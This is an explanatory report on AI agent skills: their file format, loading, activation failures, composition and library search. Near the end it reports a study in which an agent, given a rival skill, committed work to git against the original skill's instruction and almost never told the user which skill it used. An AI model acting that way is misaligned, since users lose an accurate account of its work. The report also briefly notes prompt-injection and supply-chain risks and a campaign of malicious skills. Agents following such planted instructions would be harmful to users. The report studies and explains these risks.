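# Agent skills: how AI agents use, combine and create them, and the risks of unreviewed skills

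## What is an agent skill?

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent can find, read and use when a task requires it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched the format in October 2025, and competitors including OpenAI adopted it within months. People write skills for tasks as varied as filling in PDF forms, reviewing code and analysing gene-sequencing data, and publish many of them on registries, public sites from which others can install them.

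In this report, an *agent* is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. A *tool* is a single operation, such as reading a file or running a command. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies tools, files and permissions and makes skills available. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known harnesses. The *context window* is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once, measured in *tokens* (words or pieces of words). *Prompt injection* makes an agent follow someone else's instructions by placing them in material it reads. A *supply-chain attack* reaches its victims through a component they install from someone else. Skills are vulnerable to both attacks because people install them and they consist mostly of text that the agent is supposed to obey.

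### A folder with one required file

A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which begins with a short header giving the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in plain language. Other files are optional. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) uses a skill for PDF documents as its example. Claude understood PDFs well but had trouble changing them, such as when a user wanted a form filled in. The skill's folder also contains a reference file, a separate file on forms, and a Python script that extracts the form fields from a document. The agent opens the file on forms only when there is a form to fill in, and it can run the script without reading it. This loading in stages is called progressive disclosure. Anthropic's engineers compare a skill to an onboarding guide for a new hire. The comparison is a good one because such a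 guide is written for someone who is already generally competent and supplies what an outsider could not guess.

Most skills are short. Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined 11,497 software engineering skills in *Inside the Skill Market* and found that the average SKILL.md was 2,078 tokens long, or a few pages of text. About 60 per cent set out a step-by-step procedure, and only half gave an example. Length varies widely, though. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) mentions a status-report writer of about 100 lines and an RNA-sequencing pipeline of more than 2,500.

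Skills are *model-invoked*, which means that the model decides when to use them, whereas a command typed by the user runs every time. If a user asks for a PDF form to be filled in, the model has the PDF skill's description in its context window, judges that it fits the request, and opens the instructions. The model may also judge wrongly or not consider the skill at all, so an installed skill can go unused. Vercel, a web-hosting company, tested whether a skill could give coding agents up-to-date knowledge of its framework Next.js. According to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*, the agent never called the skill in 56 per cent of cases, and its success rate was 53 per cent, the same as with no documentation. Explicit instructions to use the skill raised the success rate to 79 per cent. A compressed index of the same documentation raised it to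 100 per cent when placed in AGENTS.md, a file whose text the harness puts in the context window at every turn. The 56 per cent is not a general failure rate, because the test covered only background knowledge of one framework, and Vercel thought skills better suited to specific tasks such as upgrading a project to a new version.

### A definition in four parts

"A folder with a SKILL.md file" describes the packaging. For a definition that would also cover skills in other forms, the most careful attempt is that of Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey whose title abbreviates "systematization of knowledge". They define a skill as a tuple, S = (C, π, T, R). Write O for what the agent can observe, G for its possible goals, H for the history of its observations and actions so far, A for the basic actions open to it and Σ for its library of skills. Then:

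- C is the **applicability condition**, a function O × G → {0, 1}. Given the present observation and goal, it returns 1 if the skill is appropriate. For the PDF skill it would return 1 when the user has a form to fill in.
- π is the **policy**, a function O × H → A ∪ Σ. It maps what the agent observes and has done so far to the next step, which is either a basic action or a call to another skill.
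- T is the **termination condition**, O × H × G → {0, 1}. It returns 1 when the skill has finished, whether or not it succeeded.
- R is the **callable interface**, made up of a name, the parameters the skill takes and the type of result it returns.

The argument for including all four parts is that a skill fails in a specific way without each one. Without C, the skill doesn't specify when to use it. Without T, the caller gets no signal to continue, so skills cannot be combined. Without R, no other program can call the skill, and without π, the skill is only a label. Jiang and colleagues note that real systems often score applicability from 0 to 1 and then apply a threshold. They also don't restrict the form of π, which can be a page of prose, a Python function, a controller learned by trial and error, or a mixture.

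The definition is most useful for distinguishing skills from tools, prompt templates and plans. For an agent that prepares a company's monthly expense report, an operation that reads one receipt from disk is a **tool**, because it has a fixed interface and makes no decisions of its own. A skill for expense reports would call that tool many times, in an order that depends on what the receipts contain. Jiang and colleagues compare the difference to that between a system call and a library routine. A sentence such as "Summarise this receipt in one line", with a gap for the receipt, is a **prompt template**. It has no condition of use, end point or interface, though a skill may well contain it. The list of steps the agent writes before starting this month's report (gather the receipts, convert the currencies, fill in the form) is a **plan**, which is made for one occasion and normally gone when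 the session ends.

A **stored memory** is closer to a skill because it persists. "Finance rejected the March report because it lacked a hotel receipt" is a record of what happened. A skill would hold the resulting procedure, which is to check for hotel receipts before submitting a report. Jiang and colleagues take this distinction from cognitive psychology, where John Anderson's ACT-R theory separates declarative memory (facts and episodes) from procedural memory (what to do under which conditions). The two can be hard to separate in practice, since an agent that rewrites its note about March as a standing instruction has nearly written a skill.

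A skill also differs from a **fine-tuned model**, which its developers have trained further on examples of the task, such as several thousand finished expense reports. Such a model may have learned exactly the procedure that the skill describes, but it stores the procedure differently. *Skillware* (Fan and Lan, 2026) distinguishes behaviour that comes from learned parameters from behaviour that comes from natural-language text kept in a file, with an address and a history of changes. An accountant can open the file, correct one line and give it to a colleague who uses another vendor's model, which isn't possible with a change spread over a model's parameters. Under the four-part definition of Jiang and colleagues, a fine-tuned controller with a condition of use, an end point and an interface around it would still count as a skill. The SKILL.md format excludes such a controller because the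 procedure has to start from written instructions.

### How far SKILL.md meets the definition

Two of the four parts have obvious counterparts in the format. The description in the header corresponds to C. In its instructions to the Codex agent, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) on his weblog, OpenAI calls the description "the primary trigger signal". The body of SKILL.md, with any scripts, is the policy.

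The format defines only part of an interface. A skill has a name but no field for typed inputs or outputs, so the model must work out from the conversation what inputs to give the procedure and what form the output should take. The format also has no termination condition. Willison liked the specification's brevity but found it "quite heavily under-specified". He cites a field where developers may store any extra properties they like, and a field for listing permitted tools, which the specification marks as experimental and says support for may vary between agents.

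Jiang and colleagues say that C and T may lie outside the skill, in whatever system runs it, and that the tuple describes the logical interface wherever each function is implemented. On that reading, a SKILL.md folder satisfies the definition only together with a model. This seems right, and it means that a folder that works well with one model may work badly with another that stops too early or misjudges the description. Fan and Lan accordingly distinguish the written artifact from the run in which a model interprets it, and they don't claim that a skill behaves the same way across agent systems.

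Skill authors fill part of the gap with written instructions. Cao and colleagues found some way of verifying the result in 73.7 per cent of the software-engineering skills they examined. An instruction such as "run the tests before you finish" is the closest the format allows to a termination condition (T), but the model can overlook it, whereas a true termination condition would be a test that the harness applies. The loose format also makes skills easy to support. Willison observed that any system able to navigate and read files should be able to use them, which explains much of why other vendors adopted them so quickly.

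### From options to an open standard

The idea of a reusable procedure with conditions for starting and stopping is much older than language models. In reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and reward, Richard Sutton and colleagues proposed the *options framework* in 1999. An option consists of a set of situations in which it may start (I), a policy to follow (π), and a condition for stopping (β). A robot's option "go to the door" could start anywhere in the room, steer towards the door, and stop on arrival. Jiang and colleagues match their starting condition C to I and their stopping condition T to β. They present R, the name and parameters used to call a skill, as their addition. Options didn't need R because a higher-level policy picks among them implicitly.

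Language-model agents acquired skill libraries in 2023 with Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft and saved the programs that worked so it could reuse them. Voyager wrote these skills itself, for its own use. Anthropic added a plain file format in which people could write and share skills.

Anthropic announced Agent Skills on 16 October 2025, but its products already used the format. Six days earlier, Willison had asked Claude for a copy of its skills folder and got the instructions and scripts it used for PDF, Word, PowerPoint and Excel files. Barry Zhang, one of the engineers, traced the idea to a prototype meant to show that Claude Code, a programming product, was a general-purpose agent; it turned out to need only a command line and a file system. Within weeks of the announcement, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), developers had put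 thousands of skills on the code-hosting site GitHub and written loaders for Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, which are not Anthropic products.

By 13 December 2025, OpenAI had added support for skills to ChatGPT and Codex without announcing it. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December. OpenAI documented skills for Codex two days later and had opened them to developers through its programming interface by February 2026. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. By then, more than 70 agent platforms had integrated skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark paper from the University of Oxford, describes every major harness as shipping them. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the standard as individuals.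 The roadmap Anthropic proposed to them begins with versioned releases, a formal process for changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills, which suggests that the format had spread without any of these.

### Skills and the Model Context Protocol

The same foundation oversees the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic released as open source in November 2024. Readers easily confuse MCP with skills, but MCP is a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools and data. A company that wants agents to reach its database runs an MCP server, a program that offers a set of operations. When the model outputs a request for one of these operations, the harness relays it to the server. Before MCP, developers needed a separate adapter for each pair of model and tool. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places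 MCP in the layer between agents and tools, and classes skills as packages of reusable procedural knowledge.

In the expense example, an MCP server would give the agent access to the accounts, and a skill would hold the company's rules for turning them into a report. One skill can draw on several servers. Anthropic describes a competitor-analysis skill that combines web search, internal databases reached through MCP, and old Slack messages.

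The roles of skills and MCP servers overlap, because a skill can include a script that contacts an outside service directly, without an MCP server. In a comment that Willison quotes, Sean Lynch said MCP's real advantage over such scripts is that it can keep the handling of logins out of the agent's context window, and perhaps out of the harness too. Vendors expect people to use both skills and MCP. In August 2026 Google announced Agent Plugins 1.0.0, a specification for shipping skills and MCP servers in a single folder that different agents can load, as the Japanese outlet ITmedia's *煩雑化するAIスキル・MCPに一石を投じる共通規格「Agent Plugins 1.0.0」* (2026) reported.

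### How many public skills there are, and what they are for

The most recent figure, from October 2026, is one million skills and nearly 280 million installations. Anthropic gives this as the number published so far. *Agent Skills*, Jones's article for the Agentic AI Foundation, specifies that the million skills were listed over seven months on a single registry, skills.sh. Vercel, which operates the registry, did the counting.

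A skill's listing is weak evidence that people use it. According to *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* (2026), the APIs.io website's account of Vercel's report, the top 375 skills make up 62 per cent of installations, and the top 1.2 per cent, some 12,000 skills, make up 94 per cent. Nearly half of skills have exactly one installation. The number of skills people actually rely on is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands.

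Researchers outside the registries have gathered smaller collections. Fan and Lan worked with 138,133 SKILL.md files from 20,556 repositories after removing exact copies. Cao and colleagues searched four other marketplaces in June 2026 with 110 software-engineering keywords and gathered 775,790 records, which fell to 25,139 after they removed duplicates. Most of the duplicates were within individual marketplaces, where overlapping searches must have returned the same skill many times, so the drop is not good evidence of mass copying. Neither collection includes every skill, and adding up the registries' own totals would count many skills more than once.

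Software engineering is the largest category of skills on skills.sh by installations, with 18 per cent of the total. It is also oversupplied, since its skills draw 30 per cent fewer installations than average, while business operations, writing and cloud infrastructure have more demand than supply. Skills that serve any industry make up 66 per cent of listings and 87.5 per cent of installations. Vercel based these categories on samples and says it may revise them.

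Anthropic sorts skills by who writes them and why. Foundational skills cover work that nearly everyone does, such as handling documents and spreadsheets. Partner skills come from companies, such as the note-taking app maker Notion, that want agents to use their services well. Enterprise skills hold an organisation's internal procedures and are mostly missing from the public counts. Block keeps an internal marketplace of hundreds of skills, covering incident response, code review and experiment setup. Jones also describes Brainlabs, where employees in any job can submit a skill, and a person reviews it before it reaches colleagues' agents. Publishing a skill on an open registry doesn't guarantee that anyone has reviewed it. In one campaign, the main case study in Jiang and colleagues' paper, attackers placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace.

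## How does a model find, load and run a skill?

At the start of a session, the harness puts the names and descriptions of all installed skills into the context window, and the model uses them to choose which skill, if any, to open.

### The specification

The Agent Skills *Specification*, which defines the open standard, sets out conventions for where a skill's optional files go: code in a subfolder named scripts, further documentation in references, and templates, images and data in assets. Authors can also add any other files they like. The header of SKILL.md can have six fields and is written in YAML, a simple notation for labelled data. The instructions are in Markdown, which is plain text with light formatting marks.

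| Field | Required | Limit | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | Yes | 64 characters | Lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, identical to the directory's name |
| description | Yes | 1,024 characters | What the skill does and when to use it |
| license | No | None | Name of a licence or of a bundled licence file |
| compatibility | No | 500 characters | Needs such as a particular product, installed programs or network access |
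| metadata | No | None | Any further properties, such as author and version |
| allowed-tools | No | None | Tools approved in advance (experimental) |

The body has no required structure. Agent Skills recommends including step-by-step instructions, example inputs and outputs, and common edge cases. It also recommends keeping SKILL.md under 500 lines and linking other files directly from it, so the agent doesn't have to follow a chain of references. A validator checks the header and the naming rules, so a skill with useless instructions can pass.

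According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a skill's allowed-tools field lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user, until the user sends the next message. Despite its name, the field doesn't limit the skill to those tools, and all others remain available under the usual permission settings. An author who wants to withhold a tool needs a different field, disallowed-tools, which isn't part of the standard. Support for allowed-tools varies. An organisation can configure Claude Code to ignore the field in personal and project skills, and OpenAI's documentation for Codex doesn't mention it.

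### The PDF skill, step by step

Suppose a user gives Claude a PDF application form and asks it to fill in the blanks. Anthropic describes how the context window changes after this request.

1. The context window starts with the system prompt, the standing text that the harness places ahead of the conversation, and the user's message. The system prompt includes the name and description of the PDF skill, along with those of the other installed skills.
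2. The model judges that the request matches the PDF skill's description. It uses its ordinary command-line tool to read SKILL.md, and the whole file enters the context window.
3. Because the task is to fill in a form, the model follows the pointer in SKILL.md to forms.md and leaves reference.md unopened.
4. The model runs a Python script that extracts the form's fields. Neither the script's code nor the PDF has to enter the context window, since the model needs only the resulting list of fields.
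5. The model works out what belongs in each field and completes the form. The copy of Anthropic's skills that Willison published includes a second script for this step, which takes the values as structured data and writes them into the PDF.

The scripts save tokens. Anthropic also wants them for reliability, because a script does the same thing each time, while a model that wrote new code for every form might handle each one differently.

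Progressive disclosure depends partly on the model reading selectively, because a model that opened every file would save nothing. In the Codex instructions that Willison reproduced in December 2025, OpenAI tells the model to read only as much of SKILL.md as it needs, to open only the reference files that the request calls for, and to run existing scripts instead of retyping their code.

Claude Code can also run a skill's code without relying on the model. An author can put a shell command in the body of SKILL.md, and Claude Code runs it and replaces it with its output before the model sees the text. In Anthropic's example, a skill for summarising a programmer's recent changes uses such a command to insert the changes into the text. Claude Code checks these commands against the permission rules instead of asking the user about each one. Outside its automatic mode, it abandons the activation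 if a command lacks approval. If a skill was downloaded from a claude.ai account, Claude Code never runs these commands on the user's own machine.

### What loading costs

The specification gives a guideline of about 100 tokens for a skill's name and description and fewer than 5,000 for its instructions. If a user has 200 skills, their names and descriptions take up about 200 × 100 = 20,000 tokens at startup. Activating two skills with 5,000 tokens of instructions each adds 10,000, for a total of 30,000. Loading the instructions for all 200 skills at startup would take 200 × 5,000 = 1,000,000 tokens.

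Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SkillReducer*, put a typical context window at 128,000 to 200,000 tokens, so the full library wouldn't fit. Even at the average of 2,078 tokens that Cao and colleagues measured for software-engineering skills, 200 skill bodies would total about 416,000 tokens.

Anthropic calls the amount of material a skill can bundle "effectively unbounded". This is true of files that the agent opens on demand, but every description takes up space on every turn, whether or not anyone uses the skill. In a context window of 200,000 tokens, 200 descriptions of 100 tokens each would fill a tenth of the space, which is more than current harnesses allow. Claude Code sets aside 1 per cent by default, or about 2,000 tokens, which is enough for 20 such descriptions. When the list is too long, Claude Code keeps all the names but drops descriptions, starting with the skills the user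 invokes least. Codex allows roughly 2 per cent. It shortens descriptions first and, for very large collections, may leave out some skills and show a warning.

With 200 skills installed, the model may therefore get much less information about them than the specification's figures suggest. Claude Code's rule also seems to put new skills at a disadvantage, because an unused skill will probably be among the first to lose its description, and the model is less likely to use a skill without one. Users can raise the limit or turn other skills off, and larger libraries need a way to search for the right skill.

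Once the model has activated a skill, its instructions stay in the context window. Claude Code adds them to the conversation as a single message and doesn't read the file again on later turns. If the conversation gets so long that the harness has to summarise it, Claude Code restores the first 5,000 tokens of each skill used so far, starting with the most recently used, up to 25,000 tokens in total. Five skills of the recommended maximum length fill that limit. Claude Code then drops any skill used earlier, and the user may not notice until the agent stops following it. Anthropic suggests putting the most important instructions near the top of SKILL.md and invoking the skill again after a summary.

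### How activation fails

A skill's description has to cover both what the skill does and when to use it. The specification's example of a poor description is "Helps with PDFs." With that description, the model may well start work without the skill if a user attaches a file and writes "complete this application for me", because the request doesn't mention PDFs. The specification's better version lists text extraction, form filling and merging, and adds that the skill applies when the user mentions PDFs, forms or document extraction.

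A description can also be too broad. If the PDF skill were described as being for "any work with documents", the model might open it for a Word file and load several thousand tokens of irrelevant instructions into its context. Anthropic recommends narrowing the description or letting only the user start the skill.

Two skill descriptions can each be reasonable and still overlap. Gao and colleagues give the example of a skill for JWT authentication, which proves a user's identity with a signed token, and a skill for refreshing OAuth 2.0 tokens, which let one application act on a user's behalf in another. If both descriptions said "handles login tokens", the model would have no basis for choosing between the skills.

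Choosing the right skill from a list may be easier for a model than deciding to use a skill at all. Gao and colleagues built a program that shortens a skill's description by removing clauses one at a time, as long as a model still picks the right skill from six candidates. The other five candidates were the four most similar skills available and one that a language model wrote to be easily confused with the right one. When the researchers tried the shortened descriptions in Claude Code, 252 of 600 skills still activated on the same requests as before, while 245 needed some of the deleted clauses back and 39 needed their original description. In Claude Code the model could ignore the skills and begin the task, which probably explains much of the difference between the two tests. Vercel's agent did the same when it left the Next.js skill unused.

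The remaining 64 skills didn't activate even with their original descriptions. Gao and colleagues suspect that these skills were obsolete because the model could do the work without them. That is plausible, but poor descriptions could produce the same result.

Errors in a skill's header can also stop the model from finding the skill. If the header contains a YAML error, Claude Code loads the instructions without the header. The user can still start the skill by typing its name, but the model has no description to match. Claude Code also ignores a misspelt field name without reporting an error. An author who always starts the skill by name may not notice either fault.

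### Defects in published skills

Gao and colleagues collected 55,315 skills from public GitHub repositories and found that 26.4 per cent had no description, although the standard requires one. 44.1 per cent had either no description or one shorter than 20 tokens. Unless the user names such a skill, a model has little or no information for deciding whether to use it.

Widely used skills have better descriptions, though many are still defective. In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) examined 238 SKILL.md files, each from a different GitHub repository with at least 8,000 stars. They drew 26 pieces of advice from 29 online guides and counted each departure as a "smell", a programmer's term for a sign of poor quality. Their detector used fixed rules for five smells and a language model for the other 21. It found an average of 10.5 smells per file, and only one file had none.

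The average is less serious than it sounds, because 20 of the 26 smells are omissions, such as the lack of an example or a decision tree, and a short skill for a simple job may need neither. The most common smell, found in 94 per cent of files, was having no guidance against skipping steps. Hong and colleagues didn't run the skills, so the study measures departures from advice but not whether they make a skill work worse.

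Their figures for names and descriptions matter more, because activation depends on them. The detector flagged 32 per cent of descriptions as confusing, meaning that they failed to say what the skill does, say when to use it or include suitable keywords. It also flagged 17 per cent of names as unclear, including "dig" for a skill that looks up documentation for software libraries. Against hand-labelled files, the detector scored 0.78 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. Its accuracy probably varied considerably between smells. The researchers found confusing descriptions in 34 per cent of the 53 files they labelled by hand, close to the detector's 32 per cent. But they also found that 36 per cent of the hand-labelled files offered several tools without recommending one, while the detector found this problem in only 8 per cent of the full sample.

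Authors seldom fix these faults. Hong and colleagues traced 142 revised files through 1,199 versions between October 2025 and June 2026, and saw no sign that the faults became less common.

Both studies also found that skill authors make little use of progressive disclosure. Hong and colleagues' detector flagged 46 per cent of files for keeping low-level detail in SKILL.md that belonged in a separate document or script. In Gao and colleagues' GitHub collection, 67.5 per cent of skills consisted of SKILL.md alone, so activating one loads the whole skill. Gao and colleagues also used a language model to classify 15,107 passages from 90 skills. It labelled 38.5 per cent as rules for the agent to follow, 40.7 per cent as background, 12.9 per cent as examples and most of the rest as templates.

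Gao and colleagues tested how much of a skill's text an agent needs, using a program that keeps the rules in SKILL.md and moves the background, examples and templates to separate files that the agent can open when needed. The program cut one product-marketing skill's instructions from 2,543 tokens to 540, and shortened instructions by an average of 39 per cent across 600 skills. Agents scored 0.742 out of 1 with the shortened skills, 0.722 with the originals and 0.684 with no skill.

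The gain over the originals is small, and a language model had generated the tasks from the skills themselves. Still, the result supports the view that much of the text can be cut without loss. However, 14 per cent of the skills did worse after shortening. A recurring cause was that the program had moved an example out of SKILL.md when nothing else showed what the output should look like. Passages that aren't rules can therefore still be necessary.

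Two other figures from Gao and colleagues need similar care. They report that their program made descriptions 48 per cent shorter, but for 429 of the 600 skills the original description was missing or short, so the program wrote a new one and measured how much it could shorten that. They also count 1.67 million tokens of reference files in 100 curated skills and assume that an activated skill loads all of its references. An agent that follows the specification opens only the ones it needs, so the figure is a worst case.

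### How Claude Code and Codex differ

Users can start a skill by name, with a slash in Claude Code or a dollar sign in Codex. In both harnesses, the model can also start a skill when its description fits the task. To prevent this in Claude Code, the skill's author can set the header field disable-model-invocation, which Anthropic recommends for actions with side effects, such as deploying software or sending messages. If the model tries to start the skill anyway, Claude Code blocks the call and tells the model not to carry out the same steps another way. Codex has an equivalent setting in a separate file, agents/openai.yaml.

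Neither setting is part of the open standard, so other harnesses don't have to respect it. An author who marks a deployment skill as user-only for Claude Code can't count on that protection elsewhere. On claude.ai, the author will at least notice the problem, because an upload fails if the header contains any field outside the standard's six.

By default, Claude may activate any skill that its author hasn't reserved for the user. Claude Code's users can write permission rules that approve or deny a particular skill, or stop the model from using skills at all. Even after a skill is approved, tools outside its allowed-tools list still go through the normal permission settings. The tools on that list are a weak point because Claude Code accepts a project skill's list even in an unattended run in a folder that the user has never marked as trusted. Anthropic advises people to read the lists in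 a repository before they start the agent there.

As of May 2026, OpenAI's documentation describes no comparable rule for approving an individual skill. A user can disable a skill in the configuration file, and the skill's author can prevent the model from activating it. Otherwise, the closest thing to a consent step is a line in the Codex instructions, as Willison reproduced them, that tells the model to ask the user a brief question if it is unclear whether a skill applies.

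The harnesses also differ when two skills share a name. Codex may show both in its menu, whereas in Claude Code, their storage locations generally determine which one the command runs.

### Adding skills to an in-house agent

A team can also write its own support for skills. *Building an internal agent*, by a member of Imprint's engineering team, describes doing this so that the company could switch between model providers. The writer at first doubted that skills offered anything beyond prompts and tools, but changed their mind once Imprint had dozens of automated workflows. Many separate prompts needed the same instructions, such as how to format text for Slack, whose formatting language differs slightly from the Markdown that other tools expected. Irrelevant instructions also confused the agents.

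Imprint's harness lists the skills in the system prompt and gives the model a `load_skills` tool that loads a whole SKILL.md into the context window. Each workflow can require, allow or prohibit particular skills. The author suspects that requiring a skill is usually a mistake because the agent should decide. The team created its first skills by gathering its existing prompts, moving recurring instructions into skills and identifying the prompts that no longer needed those instructions.

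The clearest improvement was a modest one in how agents format links. Imprint wants every Slack message from an agent to end with a link to the prompt behind it. The agents had always included the link but formatted it in several ways, and with a skill the format became "(almost always) consistent". This is one engineer's impression, without a measured comparison. Imprint got this benefit after implementing only part of the skill format. Its agents couldn't yet open a skill's other files and had no sandbox, an isolated environment in which to run bundled scripts. The engineer expected both to be easy to add and wished the company had adopted skills much earlier.

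## How are several skills combined in one task?

Suppose a company asks an agent to turn twelve PDF invoices from suppliers into a spreadsheet of costs in its house style. The agent needs to use its PDF-reading, spreadsheet and house-style skills together. The open standard describes how an agent finds and loads a skill, but not how to combine several, so the agent has to work that out.

### Forms of composition

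The simplest way to combine skills is to load them together. For example, a model building a spreadsheet can follow both a spreadsheet skill, with instructions for writing formulas, and a house-style skill, with the company's date format and colours.

Skills can also run one after another. The agent reads the invoices with the PDF skill and then uses the spreadsheet skill on the extracted figures, which must be in a form the second skill can use. In Claude Code, the two skills tend to end up loaded side by side, because the PDF skill's instructions stay in the context window after the agent has finished reading.

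One skill can call another. For example, the house-style skill can tell the agent to build every table with the spreadsheet skill. Jiang and colleagues' definition allows this. In a SKILL.md file, though, the call is only a sentence in the instructions, and without a termination condition the agent has to decide when the table is done and whether to return to the house-style skill.

In a planned graph, the agent or a separate program works out the dependencies before the work starts. Each step is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second step depends on the first. The agent can read the twelve invoices in any order or all at once, but the spreadsheet depends on all twelve, and the formatting depends on the spreadsheet. If the seventh invoice is an unreadable scan, the graph shows that the other eleven readings are unaffected.

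### Choosing skills from a large library

With thousands of skills, the descriptions no longer fit in the context window. Similarity search can narrow them down without using the agent's own model. A program converts the user's request and every description into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and returns the skills whose lists are closest to the request's. This is fast, but it can miss a skill the task needs if the skill's description doesn't resemble the request. For example, "Prepare the supplier costs for Friday's board meeting" isn't very similar to the description of a PDF reader, though the task may require one.

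The model can also choose from the names and descriptions in its context window, as in Claude Code and Codex. It may infer that supplier invoices are usually PDFs, but it can only consider the skills listed there. Giving the model a search tool combines the two methods, since it can write its own queries, inspect the candidates and search again before choosing.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared a single similarity search with the combined method in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*. They gathered 34,198 skills from public repositories and added the skills that people had written for the tasks in SkillsBench, a benchmark for agents with skills. They measured the share of a task's own skills that appeared in the top five results. A single similarity search with the task description found 47.0 per cent of those skills. Claude Opus 4.6 found 63.1 per cent when it wrote its own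 queries for a similarity search, and 65.5 per cent when it could also search by keyword and the index covered the full text of each skill. With keyword search alone, it found 26.6 per cent.

Even the best method therefore missed about a third of the skills, and one missing skill can spoil a combination. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) tries to find the missing skills by following recorded links from ordinary search results to the skills they depend on. A search that found only the spreadsheet skill could then bring in the PDF skill too. But as *SkillTrace* (2026) points out, a graph of related skills doesn't determine which of them a particular task needs.

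### What happens as the library grows

Liu and colleagues also measured how much worse agents perform when they have to find skills themselves. They ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times under each of six conditions. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed for two of the three models.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has the task's own skills and must load them all | 55.4 | 41.2 |
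| Agent has the same skills and decides what to load | 51.2 | 31.6 |
| Agent has the same skills mixed with distractors | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| Agent searches a collection that includes the task's skills | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches a collection without the task's skills | 38.4 | 19.7 |
| Agent has no skills | 35.4 | 20.5 |

Claude's gain from having skills shrinks from 20 points to 3. Much of the early loss seems to come from skills that the agent had but didn't open. When loading was optional, Claude loaded all of the task's skills in 49 per cent of runs, and in 31 per cent once there were distractors. But loading more doesn't always help. The third model, Kimi K2.5, passed 38.9 per cent of runs when loading was optional and 38.5 per cent when it had to load everything.

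The top row probably overstates what skills can do in ordinary use. For example, Liu and colleagues describe a task about counting days of flooding in which the three skills together nearly give the solution. Small differences in the table also mean little. Qwen even scored two points higher with distractors than without them.

In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose the right skill more than 90 per cent of the time from libraries of up to 20 skills, but about 20 per cent of the time from libraries of 200. Both models date from 2024, and current models may well do better.

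*Skill-Use* (2026) instead found that performance fell early, as the library grew from one skill to ten, and changed little from there to 30. In most failures, the model called no skill at all. The added skills were a random sample, so most were probably easy to tell from the right one. Plausible alternatives are harder to rule out. In *SkillCoach* (2026), distractors cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's skill-selection score from 98.0 to 78.0, although the model still followed instructions well.

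### What a skill cannot declare

None of the specification's six header fields lists the other skills a skill depends on, its input and output types, or which skill takes precedence when skills conflict. Each omission could affect the invoice job.

The skill format has no field for dependencies, so the house-style skill can mention the spreadsheet skill only in free text, and someone who installs only the house-style skill may get no warning that the other is missing. The format also has no typed inputs and outputs, so nothing in it prevents the PDF skill from producing "1.234,56" as text when the spreadsheet skill expects a number. *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts skills with calls to a programming interface, where the declared types help a planner see which call can follow which. With skills, a planner has to infer this from the task.

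If the house-style skill specifies whole euros and the spreadsheet skill specifies two decimal places, the agent has to decide which instruction takes precedence. Harnesses have precedence rules for skills that share a name, but those rules don't apply here because the two skills have different names. The rules also vary between harnesses. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code uses the user's personal copy of a skill over the project's, while Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI use the project's. The project-first rule is therefore apparently not universal, although an implementation guide for the format calls it the universal convention.

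*SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts clashes between skills into hard conflicts, soft conflicts and redundancy. In a hard conflict, two instructions demand incompatible actions at the same point. In a soft conflict, their aims are in tension, as when one calls for brief code and the other for extensive comments. Some apparent conflicts disappear once it is clear when each instruction applies. In the paper's example, one spreadsheet skill recommends openpyxl, an add-on library for Python, and another allows only Python's standard library. An agent can obey both because the first instruction applies to editing workbooks and the second to auditing them.

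SkillFusion merges a set of skills into one before any task begins. It splits each skill into single instructions, labels each instruction with its type and the situations it applies to, and has a language model classify the pairs of instructions that might interact. For a hard conflict, it writes a rule about when each instruction applies or which has priority. For a soft conflict, it looks for wording that satisfies both instructions. It also deletes duplicates.

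Huang and colleagues merged five public skills for each of three benchmarks, covering spreadsheets, web browsing and software repair. Agents using their merged skills had success rates 3.8 to 4.8 points higher than agents using merged skills that a model had drafted, criticised and revised. On the spreadsheet benchmark, simply joining the five texts gave worse results than using no skill. Their method still misses some conflicts. In a check by human reviewers, the strict search for interacting pairs overlooked 24 incompatible pairs, and a broader search recovered only 14 of them.

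Finding contradictions may not be enough either. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) put two skills in the same context window and compared the agent's output with a known best answer. Most of what the agent left out didn't conflict with anything in the other skill.

### Two skills for the same job

A conflict between skills is easy to miss if the agent completes the task anyway. Yan and colleagues studied 312 pairs of public skills that do the same job, such as two skills for handling Word documents. They ran Claude Code with one skill of each pair installed and then with both, using Opus 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Adding the second skill cut the share of runs that used the original by 19.9 percentage points, whereas adding an unrelated skill cut it by 5.9. Task completion didn't fall, but the agents met requirements found only in the original skill 5.6 percentage points less often.

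One of the original skills had instructions to save a handoff note and not to change anything in git, the system that records versions of a project's files. When a rival skill was installed, the agent used it instead and committed the work to git. The user would probably not have known why, because the agent's final reply named the skill it had used in only one of the 113 runs where the rival completely replaced the original.

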